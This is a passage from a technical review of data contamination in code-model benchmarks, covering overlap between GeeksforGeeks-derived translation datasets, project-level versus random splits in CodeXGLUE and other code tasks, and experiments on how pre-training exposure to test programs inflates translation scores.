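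Rozière, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, encountered this difference when they trained TransCoder-ST, a successor to TransCoder. They trained it in rounds on its own translations, keeping those that passed automatically generated tests. To pass, a translation had to give the same outputs as the Java code, including the wrong ones, so the model learned to write a Python factorial with an artificial size limit, which fails some of the TransCoder tests. Between the third and fourth rounds, average accuracy on the TransCoder test set fell from 63.1% to 59.4% even though the model had more training pairs. Rozière and colleagues attribute the fall to mismatches of this kind. A model trained on GeeksforGeeks pairs would have learned the version that passes the TransCoder tests.

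A comparison by Fan and colleagues (2026) gives a rough idea of how much sharing GeeksforGeeks as a source might raise scores. They fine-tuned CodeT5+ on XLCoST after removing the training examples that overlap with their tests. The model then reached 73.1% on TransCoder-Uni, but averaged 54.1% on the same six translation directions in G-TransEval, where fewer of the functions come from GeeksforGeeks.

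Most of that 19-point gap probably has a cause other than the shared site. TransCoder-ST, which trained on GitHub code, shows a gap of 12 points (68.8% against 57.0%). The functions in G-TransEval use more complicated data types, which these two older models may handle badly. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, scores about the same on both benchmarks. The shared site could explain the other 7 points or so of CodeT5+'s gap, but CodeT5+ and TransCoder-ST differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

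### Do different websites prevent overlap?

Lachaux and colleagues avoided the problem with TransCoder by training it on code from more than 2.8 million GitHub repositories and taking only the validation and test functions from GeeksforGeeks. The training data had hundreds of millions of functions, but none were paired with translations. The model learned largely by back-translation. For example, it translates a Python function into Java, then trains to recover the original Python from its own imperfect Java.

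With this design, a test function could have been in TransCoder's training data only if someone had put the GeeksforGeeks solution on GitHub. Even then, the data would not have paired the Java version with the Python one. Such unpaired contamination is weaker than the overlap between XLCoST and the TransCoder set.

TransCoder-ST also learned from GitHub, but its training would have made any such copy a more serious problem. Rozière and colleagues selected Java functions that compile by themselves and use simple data types, and the code on GeeksforGeeks generally fits that description. Copied tutorial solutions would thus have been more likely than ordinary project code to be selected. The model then translated the selected functions, and the translations that passed unit tests became training pairs. If a benchmark function was among the selected functions and its translation passed, the model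 trained on that function together with a working translation.

Fan and colleagues consider direct overlap between training and test data unlikely for two open models in their study, StarCoder2 and Magicoder, because these trained mainly on GitHub code and the test functions come from GeeksforGeeks. They don't apply this reasoning to the commercial models, which they tested on newer problems instead.

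The argument is weaker now than it was in 2020, because the test functions themselves are on GitHub. Davis downloaded the TransCoder test set from the project's GitHub page in August 2020 to examine it, and XLCoST also has a GitHub page. A model trained on GitHub code collected after these releases may have been trained on the benchmark itself, even if no one copied a solution from GeeksforGeeks. Developers do filter their training data, so whether this happened has to be checked.

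Programmers also copy code between sites by hand. They paste answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow into GitHub projects, and can paste GeeksforGeeks solutions just as easily. People who use GeeksforGeeks to prepare for interviews also have a reason to keep their practice solutions in a repository. We cannot tell how many of the 568 TransCoder-Uni functions have reached GitHub this way just from knowing that GeeksforGeeks and GitHub are different sites.

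Other benchmarks of short functions give some reason for doubt, because the searches described earlier found matches for many MBPP and HumanEval problems in code from GitHub. Some of these matches are copies of the benchmarks. Others may be independent solutions, since there are few ways to write a very short function. The TransCoder functions are somewhat longer, so chance matches should be rarer, but copies of the published test set are just as possible. Searching a model's training corpus for the test functions, as Riddell and colleagues did for MBPP, would be a much better check than comparing website names.

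### Use and cleaning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test new methods on these functions. Fan and colleagues list two translation methods from 2025, InterTrans and ExeCoder, whose developers evaluated them on versions of the TransCoder set. Fan's group also ran 10 systems on TransCoder-Uni. UniTrans, which Yang, Liu and colleagues introduced with the dataset, scored highest at 91.7%. GPT-3.5 scored 90.1%, and the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.8%.

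The scores are so close that even two points of inflation could change the order. It is also odd that an old model does as well as a new one. GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the functions, but a simpler explanation is that both models may be close to the highest achievable score, failing only very hard or faulty items.

For the models they trained, Fan and colleagues removed the overlapping examples from XLCoST by hand and left the test set whole. Shojaee and colleagues had instead removed the overlap from the test set. Cleaning the training data keeps scores comparable with those of other studies, but it is impossible for anyone who has only the finished model. Fan and colleagues do not say how many examples they removed. That number would have provided a second measurement of the overlap between XLCoST and the TransCoder functions.

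Jiang and colleagues use some of the same datasets only for training. Their method, TIT, fine-tunes a model on Java and Python pairs from XLCoST, AVATAR, G-TransEval and a fourth dataset, CodeTransOcean. They then test it on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. With TIT, StarCoder2-15B's success rate in translating Python to Java rose from 39.0% to 68.3%. Shared habits from GeeksforGeeks are unlikely to explain this gain, since the HumanEval-X problems do not come from that site.

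However, by 2025 all 400 G-TransEval pairs had gone into the training and validation data, including the functions that G-TransEval had taken from the 2020 TransCoder test set. If a later study tested one of these models on TransCoder-Uni, some test items would already be in that data, and researchers would have to trace the history of two other datasets to notice.

To limit leakage, Jiang and colleagues removed duplicates and dropped any training example whose syntax tree was more than 0.9 similar (out of a maximum of 1) to that of a validation example. They describe no such check against HumanEval-X, the test set they used for their results.

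For the last stage of training, Jiang and colleagues list 9,861 XLCoST pairs for training and 483 for validation. The total, 10,344, is exactly the number of Java and Python program pairs in XLCoST's own training, validation and test parts combined (8,991 + 471 + 882). Either the filter removed nothing from XLCoST or the counts were made before filtering. The match also suggests that Jiang and colleagues pooled the three parts and divided them again, in which case most of XLCoST's official test programs are in the training data of these models.

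## Does it matter if training and test code come from the same software projects?

Unlike GeeksforGeeks solutions, the functions in a larger software project depend on one another. The best-known dataset for translating such code is the Java and C# set in CodeXGLUE, a 2021 collection of benchmarks for code models. All its training and test pairs come from the same four projects. *I Can't Share Code, but I need Translation* (2025), a study of federated training for translation models, still takes its data from this set.

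### The CodeXGLUE translation set

For *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) needed projects that exist in both Java and C#. They chose Lucene, the Office-document library POI, the version-control library JGit and the parser generator Antlr. Developers wrote all four in Java first and later ported them to C#.

A port usually keeps the folders and names of the original, so a program can find the pairs automatically. Researchers have built Java and C# datasets in this way since 2013, according to Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2021), in *Using Document Similarity Methods to Create Parallel Datasets for Code Translation*. Lu and colleagues looked for methods with the same signature (name and parameters), in classes with the same or similar names, in the same or similar folders. They then discarded:

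- duplicate pairs, and methods with more than one possible partner
- pairs whose shared tokens came to less than a third of the method's length
- methods with an empty body or with no data flow between variables.

This left 11,800 pairs, averaging about 39 tokens in Java and 46 in C#. Lu and colleagues randomly chose 500 pairs for validation and 1,000 for testing, and used the remaining 10,300 for training.

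The draw did not depend on a method's project or class, so for a given test method, any other pair in the pool has an 87% chance of being in the training set. If the test method's class has three other methods in the pool, the chance that none of them is in the training set is about 0.2%. Projects average 2,950 pairs each, so the training set almost certainly contains many examples from the test method's project.

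### Learning from sibling methods

One pair in the dataset contains the constructor (the method that sets up a new object) for the Lucene class `PersianCharFilterFactory`. The constructor receives a set of named options and raises an error if any are left over. Lucene has dozens of similar factory classes, and many of their constructors contain the same check. A model trained on some of them has already seen nearly the whole answer apart from the class name. These near-duplicates would count as item overlap. Lu and colleagues removed duplicate pairs but describe no search for near-duplicates.

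Even less similar siblings show the model the project's porting conventions, which are the choices its developers made where C# offers several options. In the Lucene constructor, `!args.isEmpty()` became `args.Count > 0`, and `IllegalArgumentException` became `System.ArgumentException`. A translator who had never seen the port might write `args.Count != 0` and plain `ArgumentException`, which do the same thing in a file that imports the `System` namespace. That translation would fail exact match and get a BLEU score of about 84 instead of 100, counting the quoted error message as one token. Computational accuracy would not have this problem, but it is hard to measure here because many methods cannot run without the rest of their project.

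A model can copy many of the names from the Java input, even if it hasn't trained on the project. Agarwal and colleagues took 10,300 Java methods from a version of this data and searched for the C# method with the most similar wording to each. Two simple word-matching techniques found the correct C# method 87% to 88% of the time. Sibling methods therefore help mostly with the parts that change between the languages.

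Nobody appears to have published a split of this dataset by project, so the inflation from shared projects remains unmeasured. Such a split would give only a rough estimate, because the dataset has just four projects and the result could depend heavily on which one the evaluators held out. The pre-training data may also contain the dataset's methods, a separate problem that Hernández López and colleagues studied.

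### Predicting method names

Researchers have compared such splits in other code tasks. *ESALE* (2024), a study of generating English descriptions of code, includes a Java dataset split by project because code from the same project tends to be very similar. The best-known comparison uses a task in which a model predicts a Java method's name from its body. As in translation, the model must produce the names that a project's developers would use.

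Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) introduced code2seq in *CODE2SEQ* and compared it with an earlier model, code2vec. They scored the words in each predicted name with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted words that are right) and recall (the share of the real name's words the model finds).

The code2vec dataset was split by file, so files from the same project could be in both the training and test sets. Alon and colleagues built Java-Large from about 9,500 popular GitHub projects and split it by project instead, with about 9,000 projects for training, 250 for validation and 300 for testing.

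| Model | F1 on the code2vec dataset (split by file) | F1 on Java-Large (split by project) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| code2vec | 58.4% | 42.7% |
| code2seq | 66.6% | 59.2% |

Alon and colleagues think the split is the likely reason code2vec scored lower on Java-Large. When training and test files come from the same project, the test set contains method names the model has already seen in training, and often duplicated code.

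The difference between the two models fits this explanation. code2vec can only choose among complete names from its training data, whereas code2seq can assemble new names from separate words. code2vec scores 15.7 points lower on Java-Large, and code2seq only 7.4 points lower. The choice of split can therefore also change the apparent gap between two models. But the two datasets contain different code, and Java-Large may be harder, so the drops do not measure inflation.

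#### Copies between projects

Allamanis also found that splitting Java-Large by project, rather than randomly by file, reduces the share of test files with a near-duplicate in the training data from 24.1% to 8.9%.

The real effect of keeping projects apart is probably larger. The 24.1% assumes that 60% of the files go to training, while Alon and colleagues put about 95% of their examples there. About 31% of the files in Java-Large have a near-duplicate somewhere in the corpus. With a random split that put 95% of files in training, nearly all of the test files among these would have a near-duplicate in the training data. Keeping projects apart would then reduce the share of test files with a near-duplicate in training from about 30% to 8.9%.

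The remaining 8.9% are files that also exist in other projects. Splitting by project therefore reduces item overlap but does not rule it out.

Code2vec's scores on Java-Large give a rough idea of how much the copies matter compared with other similarities within a project. When Allamanis split the data by file, removing the copies from the test set lowered code2vec's F1 from 51.0% to 44.7%. When Alon and colleagues split the data by project, its F1 was 42.7%, only 2 points lower.

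This comparison probably understates the effect of shared projects, because two other differences should have helped Alon and colleagues' model. It was trained on about 95% of the data, while Allamanis trained on half of the files, and its test set still contained some copies.

### Finding vulnerable lines

Vulnerability detection models look for code that an attacker could exploit. In *LineVD*, Hin and Chen (2022) trained one to find the vulnerable lines in C and C++ functions. Their data came from more than 300 open-source projects and included about 10,000 vulnerable functions.

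With a random split of the functions, 80% of them for training, the model reached an F1 of 36.0%. It was then tested on each of the ten projects with the most vulnerable functions, after training only on the other projects. Its F1 averaged 28.7%, ranging from 25.0% on the emulator QEMU to 33.3% on the image library ImageMagick.

Hin and Chen suggest that shared variable and function names help the model in the random split. The effect looks smaller on their other measures. One of these, ROCAUC, is the chance that the model scores a random vulnerable line higher than a random safe one. It was 91.3% with the random split and between 90.3% and 92.8% on the held-out projects, so the model ranked lines about equally well in unfamiliar code.

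The lower F1 comes mostly from precision, which fell from 27.1% to between 17.7% and 24.9%. Precision depends on how common vulnerable lines are. If they are rarer in a held-out project, a larger share of the lines the model flags will be false alarms, even if it classifies vulnerable and safe lines just as accurately. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the share of vulnerable lines in each test set rather than the model's unfamiliarity with the project.

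A smaller training set is unlikely to be the main cause. The browser project Chromium supplies 30% of the vulnerable functions, so holding it out removes a large part of the training data. Yet the model's F1 on Chromium was 29.8%, slightly above the average for the ten projects.

### Filtering static-analysis warnings

The largest drop comes from a study of static-analysis tools, which look for likely problems in code without running it. Developers ignore many of the warnings these tools produce. In *Towards Better Static Code Analysis Reports*, Aladics, Ferenc and colleagues (2026) trained a model called STAF to predict which warnings developers would act on.

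Aladics and colleagues' dataset has about a million warnings from 102 Java projects on GitHub. About 13% of the warnings are "actionable", meaning that developers fixed them in a later commit (a recorded change to the code). The researchers first trained on a random 80% of the warnings, then repeated the experiment, training on the warnings from 80% of the projects. They call the first setting "within-project", although it pools the warnings from all the projects.

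The table gives F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Model | F1, random split | F1, split by project | MCC, random split | MCC, split by project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAF | 89% | 31% | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| PRISM-3 | 78% | 15% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| DeepInferEnhance | 64% | 11% | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5, with examples in the prompt | 27% | 25% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

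STAF is nearly useless for filtering warnings from unfamiliar projects. Its published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 18% of the warnings in the held-out projects were actionable. Marking all of them as actionable would give an F1 of about 31%, the same as STAF's. STAF's MCC is above zero, however, so it does somewhat better than guessing.

The dataset's definition of an actionable warning may explain why the drop is so large. Aladics and colleagues say the labels reflect maintenance decisions across a whole project. If one team fixes every warning about outdated syntax and another ignores them all, a model that has seen some of each team's warnings can predict the rest from that team's habits, without judging whether a fix would be useful.

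This problem affects translation less, because a team's habits do not determine whether a translation is correct, though they do affect how closely it matches the reference, as in the Lucene example. The 58-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how far scores would fall on the CodeXGLUE set, especially under computational accuracy.

GPT-5's results partly check whether the held-out projects were simply harder. Aladics and colleagues did not train it on the dataset, and its scores hardly changed between the two settings. But they tested it on only 100 warnings, and the prompt included 10 examples in one setting and 15 in the other. Its scores were also close to chance in both settings, so they had little room to fall.

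### A study that found the opposite

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names*, found that models did slightly better on projects that were not in their training data. An inconsistent name does not properly convey what the method does. For example, developers renamed `getAddress` to `getDestinationAddress` because the method returned only the destination address.

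Wang and colleagues tested five approaches to finding inconsistent method names, using code from 430 open-source projects. Half of the test methods had inconsistent names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores are averages over ten rounds, each using test methods from a different tenth of the projects.

| Approach | Accuracy within projects | Accuracy across projects | Change, in points |
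| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMCC | 52.4% | 55.9% | +3.5 |
| CAN | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 |
| MNire | 56.8% | 60.5% | +3.7 |
| Cognac | 55.3% | 55.7% | +0.4 |
| GTNM | 56.6% | 58.4% | +1.8 |

Not all of these gains are reliable. MNire did better across projects in all ten rounds, but Cognac did so in only six. IRMCC got better at recognising inconsistent names but worse at recognising consistent ones, for which its F1 fell from 53.0% to 48.7%.

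This comparison is better than the others in one respect, because Wang and colleagues used the same test methods in both settings, so differences in test difficulty cannot explain the result. But the training sets differed in other ways besides whether they included the test projects.

For the cross-project setting, Wang and colleagues trained the models on the latest version of the other projects. For the within-project setting, they used only code from before the oldest commit that supplied test data, so that no model could learn from later code. They also removed every test method from the training data. These precautions took away some of the advantages that a random split gives a model.

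The within-project training set was also smaller, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why accuracy was lower. If so, extra data from other projects helped more than familiarity with the project did. Familiarity may also be a disadvantage in this task. The models learn which names usually go with which code, so training on a project's poor names may lead them to treat similar names as normal.

Rao and Chimalakonda (2026) found that extra data from another project can help with bug localization, in which a model reads a bug report and ranks the files most likely to contain the bug. For 63 pairs of Python projects, they trained three models on about 20% of one project's bug reports, then trained them again with all of the other project's reports added.

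The added data improved the model TRANP-CNN on 81% of the pairs and made it worse on about 10%. It improved BLAZE on 60% and made it worse on about 30%. A third model, COOBA, also got worse on about 30%. The size of the training set is therefore a plausible explanation for Wang and colleagues' result, but more data from elsewhere does not reliably help every model. The projects in this experiment also had very little data of their own, with 24 to 271 bug reports in the 20% share.

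To separate the effect of familiarity with a project from that of training-set size, evaluators would have to keep both the test methods and the amount of training data the same. On the CodeXGLUE set, for example, they could train one copy of a model on pairs from all four projects and another on an equal number of pairs from Lucene, POI and Antlr only, then test both on the same JGit methods. The difference between their scores would estimate how much training on JGit's own code had helped.

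### When a mixed split is fair

It is reasonable to include projects seen in training in a test if people will use the tool on those projects. This follows from Allamanis's principle that test data should resemble the code a tool will be used on. Wang and colleagues consider it useful to test both with and without such projects. Developers can add checked examples from their own project to the training data, but they then have to train a new model for each project.

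A team translating code may be in the same position. If it has ported most of a system by hand and wants a model to do the rest, it can fine-tune the model on the finished part. An evaluation that splits the data by project would then underestimate how useful the model is to the team.

A score on the CodeXGLUE set is best read as an estimate of how well a model translates the last eighth of a port when the other seven-eighths are available as examples. A company that is only starting to port its system has no such examples, so the score may overestimate how well the model would translate its code.

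Even for a team that is finishing a port, a random split can overstate how well a model would perform. The training set may contain methods that developers wrote after the test methods, perhaps by copying and editing them. In real use, the model would have only the earlier code. It would be fairer to train the model on methods the team had ported by a certain date and test it on those the team ported later. Wang and colleagues' within-project setting follows this principle, but CodeXGLUE's random split does not.

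Splitting by date does not remove all near-duplicates, because developers often base new code on old code. If someone adds another filter factory to Lucene, its constructor may be almost identical to one in the training data. The new constructor belongs in the test if developers would give it to the model to translate, but not if they would copy the old one's C# version and change the name by hand.

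## Does seeing test programs during pre-training raise translation scores?

All four projects in the CodeXGLUE translation set are public, so a model may have read the test methods in pre-training. Whether this raises its score depends mainly on whether it saw both versions of a program together and how much training came afterwards. Seeing only one version has usually made little difference, and long fine-tuning can remove even the effect of seeing both. The score probably rises most for a large model that has seen both versions and is tested without fine-tuning, but nobody appears to have measured this for code translation.

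### Twin models with different pre-training data

Hernández López and colleagues searched for the CodeXGLUE methods in CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions used to pre-train CodeBERT, CodeT5 and other code models. They found near-duplicates for 22.4% of the test set. Because they searched only Java and Python code, the matches must be with the Java method in each pair. A model pre-trained on this data has therefore seen some of the Java inputs but not their C# translations, which is input-only exposure.

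One experiment compared two models pre-trained from scratch with the same design as CodeT5. Both trained on the same 100,000 functions from CodeSearchNet. The exposed model also trained on 29,000 functions that match code in the fine-tuning datasets, and the control on 29,000 other functions that match none of that code. Each model went through its data 20 times.

Hernández López and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the CodeXGLUE training pairs, ten times each with different random seeds, and tested them only on the items with a match in CodeSearchNet. Because the test items are the same for both models, the difference between their scores estimates A_seen − A_0, the gain from exposure. The table gives average BLEU scores for three fine-tuning methods.

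| Fine-tuning method | Exposed model | Control | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 87.56 | 87.41 | 0.15 |
| LoRA | 83.21 | 82.25 | 0.96 |
| Prefix tuning | 70.02 | 58.77 | 11.25 |

The differences are statistically significant with LoRA and prefix tuning but not with full fine-tuning. Scores after full fine-tuning vary enough between runs that the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about one point.

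The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller because only 22.4% of the test items have a match. Inflation would be about 2.5 BLEU points with prefix tuning (0.224 × 11.25) and about 0.2 with LoRA. These figures are approximate because a benchmark's BLEU score is not exactly the average of its items' scores.

### How fine-tuning affects memorised code

A model stores what it has learned, including any code it has memorised, in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Full fine-tuning can change all of them to improve translation of the training pairs, and nothing protects what the model learned in pre-training. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

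LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices (a table of numbers), the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and fine-tuning changes only B and A. B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W. Hernández López and colleagues set r to 8. A 768 × 768 weight matrix, a typical size for a model like CodeT5, has 589,824 numbers, while B and A together have 12,288, about 2% as many. A correction this small can change the model's behaviour in only a limited number of ways, which leaves more of the earlier learning intact.

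Prefix tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains a short series of extra vectors, 20 in this experiment, which each layer of the model processes as if they were tokens in front of the input. The model therefore retains everything it memorised, and the vectors only affect how it uses that material.

The gain from exposure therefore increases as fine-tuning changes fewer weights, as expected if more of the memorised code survives. But the gain could also be larger with prefix tuning because it produces a much weaker translator (58.77 against 87.41 without exposure), which has more room to benefit from familiar input. The translation results can't separate the two explanations.

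Exposure also distorts comparisons between fine-tuning methods. On these test items, full fine-tuning beats prefix tuning by 28.6 points if the models have not seen the code before, but by only 17.5 points if they have. A researcher who tested only exposed models would underestimate how far prefix tuning falls behind full fine-tuning.

#### Evidence from other tasks

Experiments on code search, in which a model finds the code that best matches an English query, give clearer evidence of memorization. Hernández López and colleagues froze between 1 and 11 of a model's 12 layers so that fine-tuning could not change them. The more layers they froze, the larger the exposed model's lead over the control on the exposed items.

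Freezing layers generally lowers scores, but the exposed model lost less on the items it had seen. With each extra frozen layer, its score fell by about 0.25 points on those items and 0.41 on the others. The control lost about the same on both groups, 0.37 and 0.38 points. If exposure had only made the model better at code search in general, its losses should also have been similar on both groups.

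The gap between scores on seen and unseen items also widens as more layers are frozen in CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, three published models pre-trained on CodeSearchNet.

Some individual outputs also show what the exposed model remembered. After fine-tuning on English descriptions of Java methods, it described a method that reads a single character almost exactly as the original documentation did. The description ended with advice that nobody could work out from the code alone, about when subclasses should override the method. The model described another method, which paints an arrow, as painting the background of a button, although its pre-training data had included the correct description.

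Larger models also forget some of their pre-training data when they are fine-tuned. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested whether StarCoder2-15B could be made to reproduce its training data. The model reproduced 54.9% of the extractable pre-training data before fine-tuning and still reproduced 23.5% afterwards.

#### The gap with prefix tuning

An 11-point gain is surprising when pre-training included only the Java side of the pairs. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the projects. The 29,000 extra functions match code anywhere in the fine-tuning datasets, including their training parts, so the exposed model was also pre-trained on many other methods from Lucene and the other three projects. Translation scores for the test items without a match would show whether it was better at these projects in general, but Hernández López and colleagues do not report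 them.

Chance could also have affected the results. The ten random seeds apply only to fine-tuning, and every translation result comes from the same two pre-trained models, which may have differed in quality for reasons unrelated to the overlap.

### Exposure to one or both sides of a pair

Yang and colleagues tested input-only, output-only, unpaired and paired exposure separately. They pre-trained two small models, RoBERTa (125 million weights) and GPT-2 (150 million), from scratch on functions from CodeSearchNet. For each kind of exposure, they added the relevant parts of the test items to the pre-training data and removed an equal number of other functions. For paired exposure, they joined the two versions of a program into a single training example, with a separator between them.

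The models saw each added example 20 times, once in each pass over the pre-training data. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 50 passes over each task's training pairs. The table gives RoBERTa's scores on CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU that ignores the most common token sequences. The Java-to-C# items come from CodeXGLUE and the Python-to-Java items from AVATAR.

| Exposure | Java to C# | Python to Java |
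| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.00 | 55.38 |
| Input only | 75.57 | 55.64 |
| Output only | 76.17 | 55.43 |
| Unpaired | 76.16 | 55.99 |
| Paired | 76.09 | 55.78 |

None of the exposed models did significantly better than the control. Java-to-C# translation scores vary so little between runs that the experiment would probably have detected a gain of even half a point from paired exposure. GPT-2 did not benefit either, scoring 30.94 after paired exposure and 30.88 without it.

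RoBERTa is a poor test of memorisation because it learns to fill in hidden tokens in pre-training and needs an added decoder before it can write a translation. GPT-2 writes one token after another in both pre-training and the test, so Yang and colleagues had expected it to reproduce the pairs it had seen.

#### GPT-2 without fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning had hidden the effect, Yang and colleagues tested the same GPT-2 models straight after pre-training.

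| Direction | Measure | Paired exposure | No exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java to C# | CrystalBLEU | 34.83 | 21.03 |
| | CodeBLEU | 41.48 | 10.00 |
| Python to Java | CrystalBLEU | 13.21 | 11.43 |
| | CodeBLEU | 15.17 | 13.95 |

All four differences are significant. On Java to C# translation, the exposed model scored higher before fine-tuning (34.83) than after (30.94). Fine-tuning presumably made the model better at translating new code, but forgetting the answers to these test items lowered its score by more.

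However, memorised answers account for only part of the 13.8-point gap on CrystalBLEU. The control had trained only on Java functions, so it had never seen C# or any example of a translation. The exposed model had seen 1,000 translated pairs, which could have taught it what C# looks like and that a C# version follows the separator. This would help it translate even Java methods it had not seen. A better control would have trained on 1,000 pairs from outside the test set.

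In another experiment, Yang and colleagues partly solved this problem by fine-tuning both models on 500 examples for between 1 and 50 passes, so that both had seen the task before the test. The exposed model stayed ahead for about the first five passes on nearly all tasks, and then the gap gradually closed. Memorised answers therefore seem to help, but long enough fine-tuning, even on a small dataset, can remove the advantage.

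These results have two weaknesses. First, GPT-2 translated poorly. After full fine-tuning, it scored about 31 from Java to C#, while RoBERTa scored 76, so a more capable model of the same type as GPT-2 may behave differently. Second, the control for Java to C# may have had some exposure to the test data. Hernández López and colleagues found near-duplicates of many of the Java test methods in CodeSearchNet, and Yang and colleagues do not describe searching for them. The input-only experiment may therefore have compared a model that had seen all of the Java methods with one that had seen some of them.

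### LLaMA and StarCoder

Yang and colleagues lacked the resources to pre-train large models, so they built test items from code that existing models had already seen. They used two models from 2023, LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion). The code in both models' pre-training data is public. Neither model was fine-tuned, and the prompt included one solved example.

For input-only exposure, the researchers selected 100 Java functions from each model's training data and translated them into C# by hand. For output-only exposure, they started with C# functions and wrote the Java versions.

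Unpaired exposure was harder to arrange, because the training data had to contain both a Java function and a C# function that does the same job. The researchers matched functions by name in LLaMA's training data, which gave over 90 million candidate pairs. They narrowed these to 13,462 by automatically comparing the functions' structure, then chose 100 by hand.

The researchers had no control copy of either model trained without the test programs, so they changed the test items instead. They replaced parts of variable and function names in both versions of each program, for example turning `fieldName` into `fieldIdentifier`. The table compares CrystalBLEU scores on the original and renamed items for translation from Java to C#.

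| Exposure | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, renamed | StarCoder, original | StarCoder, renamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input only | 46.06 | 45.12 | 52.03 | 54.17 |
| Output only | 44.51 | 44.36 | 45.08 | 44.93 |
| Unpaired | 38.27 | 36.57 | 51.02 | 51.76 |

Neither model did significantly better on the original items, and the results from Python to Java were similar. But some of these scores vary a lot between runs. LLaMA's 1.7-point lead under unpaired exposure could be chance or a small real gain that the experiment could not confirm.

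#### Paired exposure

Paired exposure raised the large models' scores, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on writing code from a description and describing code in English. The models scored 5.62% to 21.82% higher on the original items than on the renamed ones when writing code, and 6.50% to 18.43% higher when describing it. These percentages are relative to the score on the renamed items, so a small gain can look large when that score is low. For example, the 21.82% is a rise from 4.72 to 5.75 on CrystalBLEU. The largest gain in points was for StarCoder describing Java methods, which rose from 40.42 to 47.87 on ROUGE-L, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with a reference text.

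The researchers did not test paired exposure in translation because suitable pairs were hard to find. Programmers usually put a function's description next to its code, but they rarely write the same function in two languages in one file. There is therefore no translation result for the only kind of exposure that clearly raised the large models' scores.

Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to keep rebuilding translation benchmarks as training cutoffs advance, because the two versions of a program rarely appear together in training data. This argument is reasonable for ordinary project code but riskier for published benchmarks, which may store both versions in the same file.

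#### Renamed programs as a control

A renamed program is still a near-duplicate, so a model that has memorised the original may also translate the renamed version well, which would make the comparison understate the inflation. But renaming could also make the code harder for any model, because the new names are less natural, and the comparison would then overstate the inflation. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) found that renaming has more effect than changing a program's structure, and that structural changes sometimes improved the models' performance.

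Renaming by itself probably did not make the items much harder, because in the tests of input-only and output-only exposure, the models mostly did no worse on the renamed items.

Renaming can still shift a score. With unpaired exposure, LLaMA's CodeBLEU score for translating Python to Java was 24.80 on the original items and 26.54 on the renamed ones, and both scores hardly varied between runs. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 1.000 for this comparison, which suggests that they tested only for gains from exposure. The 1.7-point difference is about as large as many of the gains they found when the models wrote code after paired exposure, so those gains are less convincing than the gains of up to 7 points on descriptions.

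The result may also depend on the choice of programs. Yang and colleagues repeated each test five times on the same 100 programs, which measures how much a model's answers vary but not whether another 100 programs would give the same result.

### Evidence from human languages

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a controlled experiment on paired exposure for human languages, using larger models. They pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 325 billion tokens of text. They took their test items from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Before starting, they removed the items that already had a close match in the training data, around 10%.

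They then continued training from saved copies of the partly trained models, with test items mixed in. The exposed and unexposed models therefore shared much of their training, which makes other differences between them less likely. The researchers varied which side or sides of a pair the model saw, how often, and at what stage of training. When the model saw both sides, the text had exactly the same format as the test prompt.

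The table shows how many BLEU points exposure to the test programs added when it came after 90% of the training. The figures are averages of the published results over 13 translation directions.

| Copies of each item | Source only (8 billion) | Target only (8 billion) | Paired (8 billion) | Paired (1 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| 10 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 | +3.4 |
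| 100 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 | +5.2 |

A single copy of each pair raised the larger model's average by 2 points. The largest gains, up to 30 points, came from spreading the copies evenly through training. Kocyigit and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their training data.

Paired test items are also good training material, so part of the gain could be real improvement. The researchers therefore also tested the models on WMT 2024, which they had not added to the training data. From English to German, adding 100 copies late in training raised the larger model's score on the 2023 test from 30.95 to 47.55, but raised its score on the 2024 test only from 24.01 to 26.14, so most of the 16.6-point gain was specific to the items the model had seen. With a single copy, the score rose 3.4 points on the 2023 test and 1.1 points on the 2024 test, so about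 a third of the 2023 gain may have been real improvement.

The effect of training on test items also faded during ordinary pre-training. In one case, the larger model was trained on 100 copies of the German-to-English test early on, and its score jumped to about 70. By the end of training, about 100,000 steps later, the score had fallen to about 40, still above the unexposed model's 33.59.

Seeing the source and target texts as separate examples also raised scores, by more than seeing the target alone but by less than seeing them as a pair. This does not necessarily contradict the results for LLaMA and StarCoder, since an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect with 100 programs and renamed controls.

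Exposure made no difference for languages that the models could barely translate. Even 100 copies of a test in Wolof, Yoruba or Achinese left the larger model with BLEU scores below 2. If the same holds for programming languages, exposure should matter little for one that is almost absent from the pre-training data, such as ArkTS. Among the languages the models could translate, exposure helped more with translation out of English, where scores were lower without it.

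These gains may be smaller for code. A good translation of a sentence can be worded in many ways, so a model that remembers the reference has a large advantage in BLEU. In code translation, the input program already supplies most of the names and much of the structure, so a good model may reach a high BLEU score without having seen the answer. That leaves less room for inflation.

### Applying the results to current models

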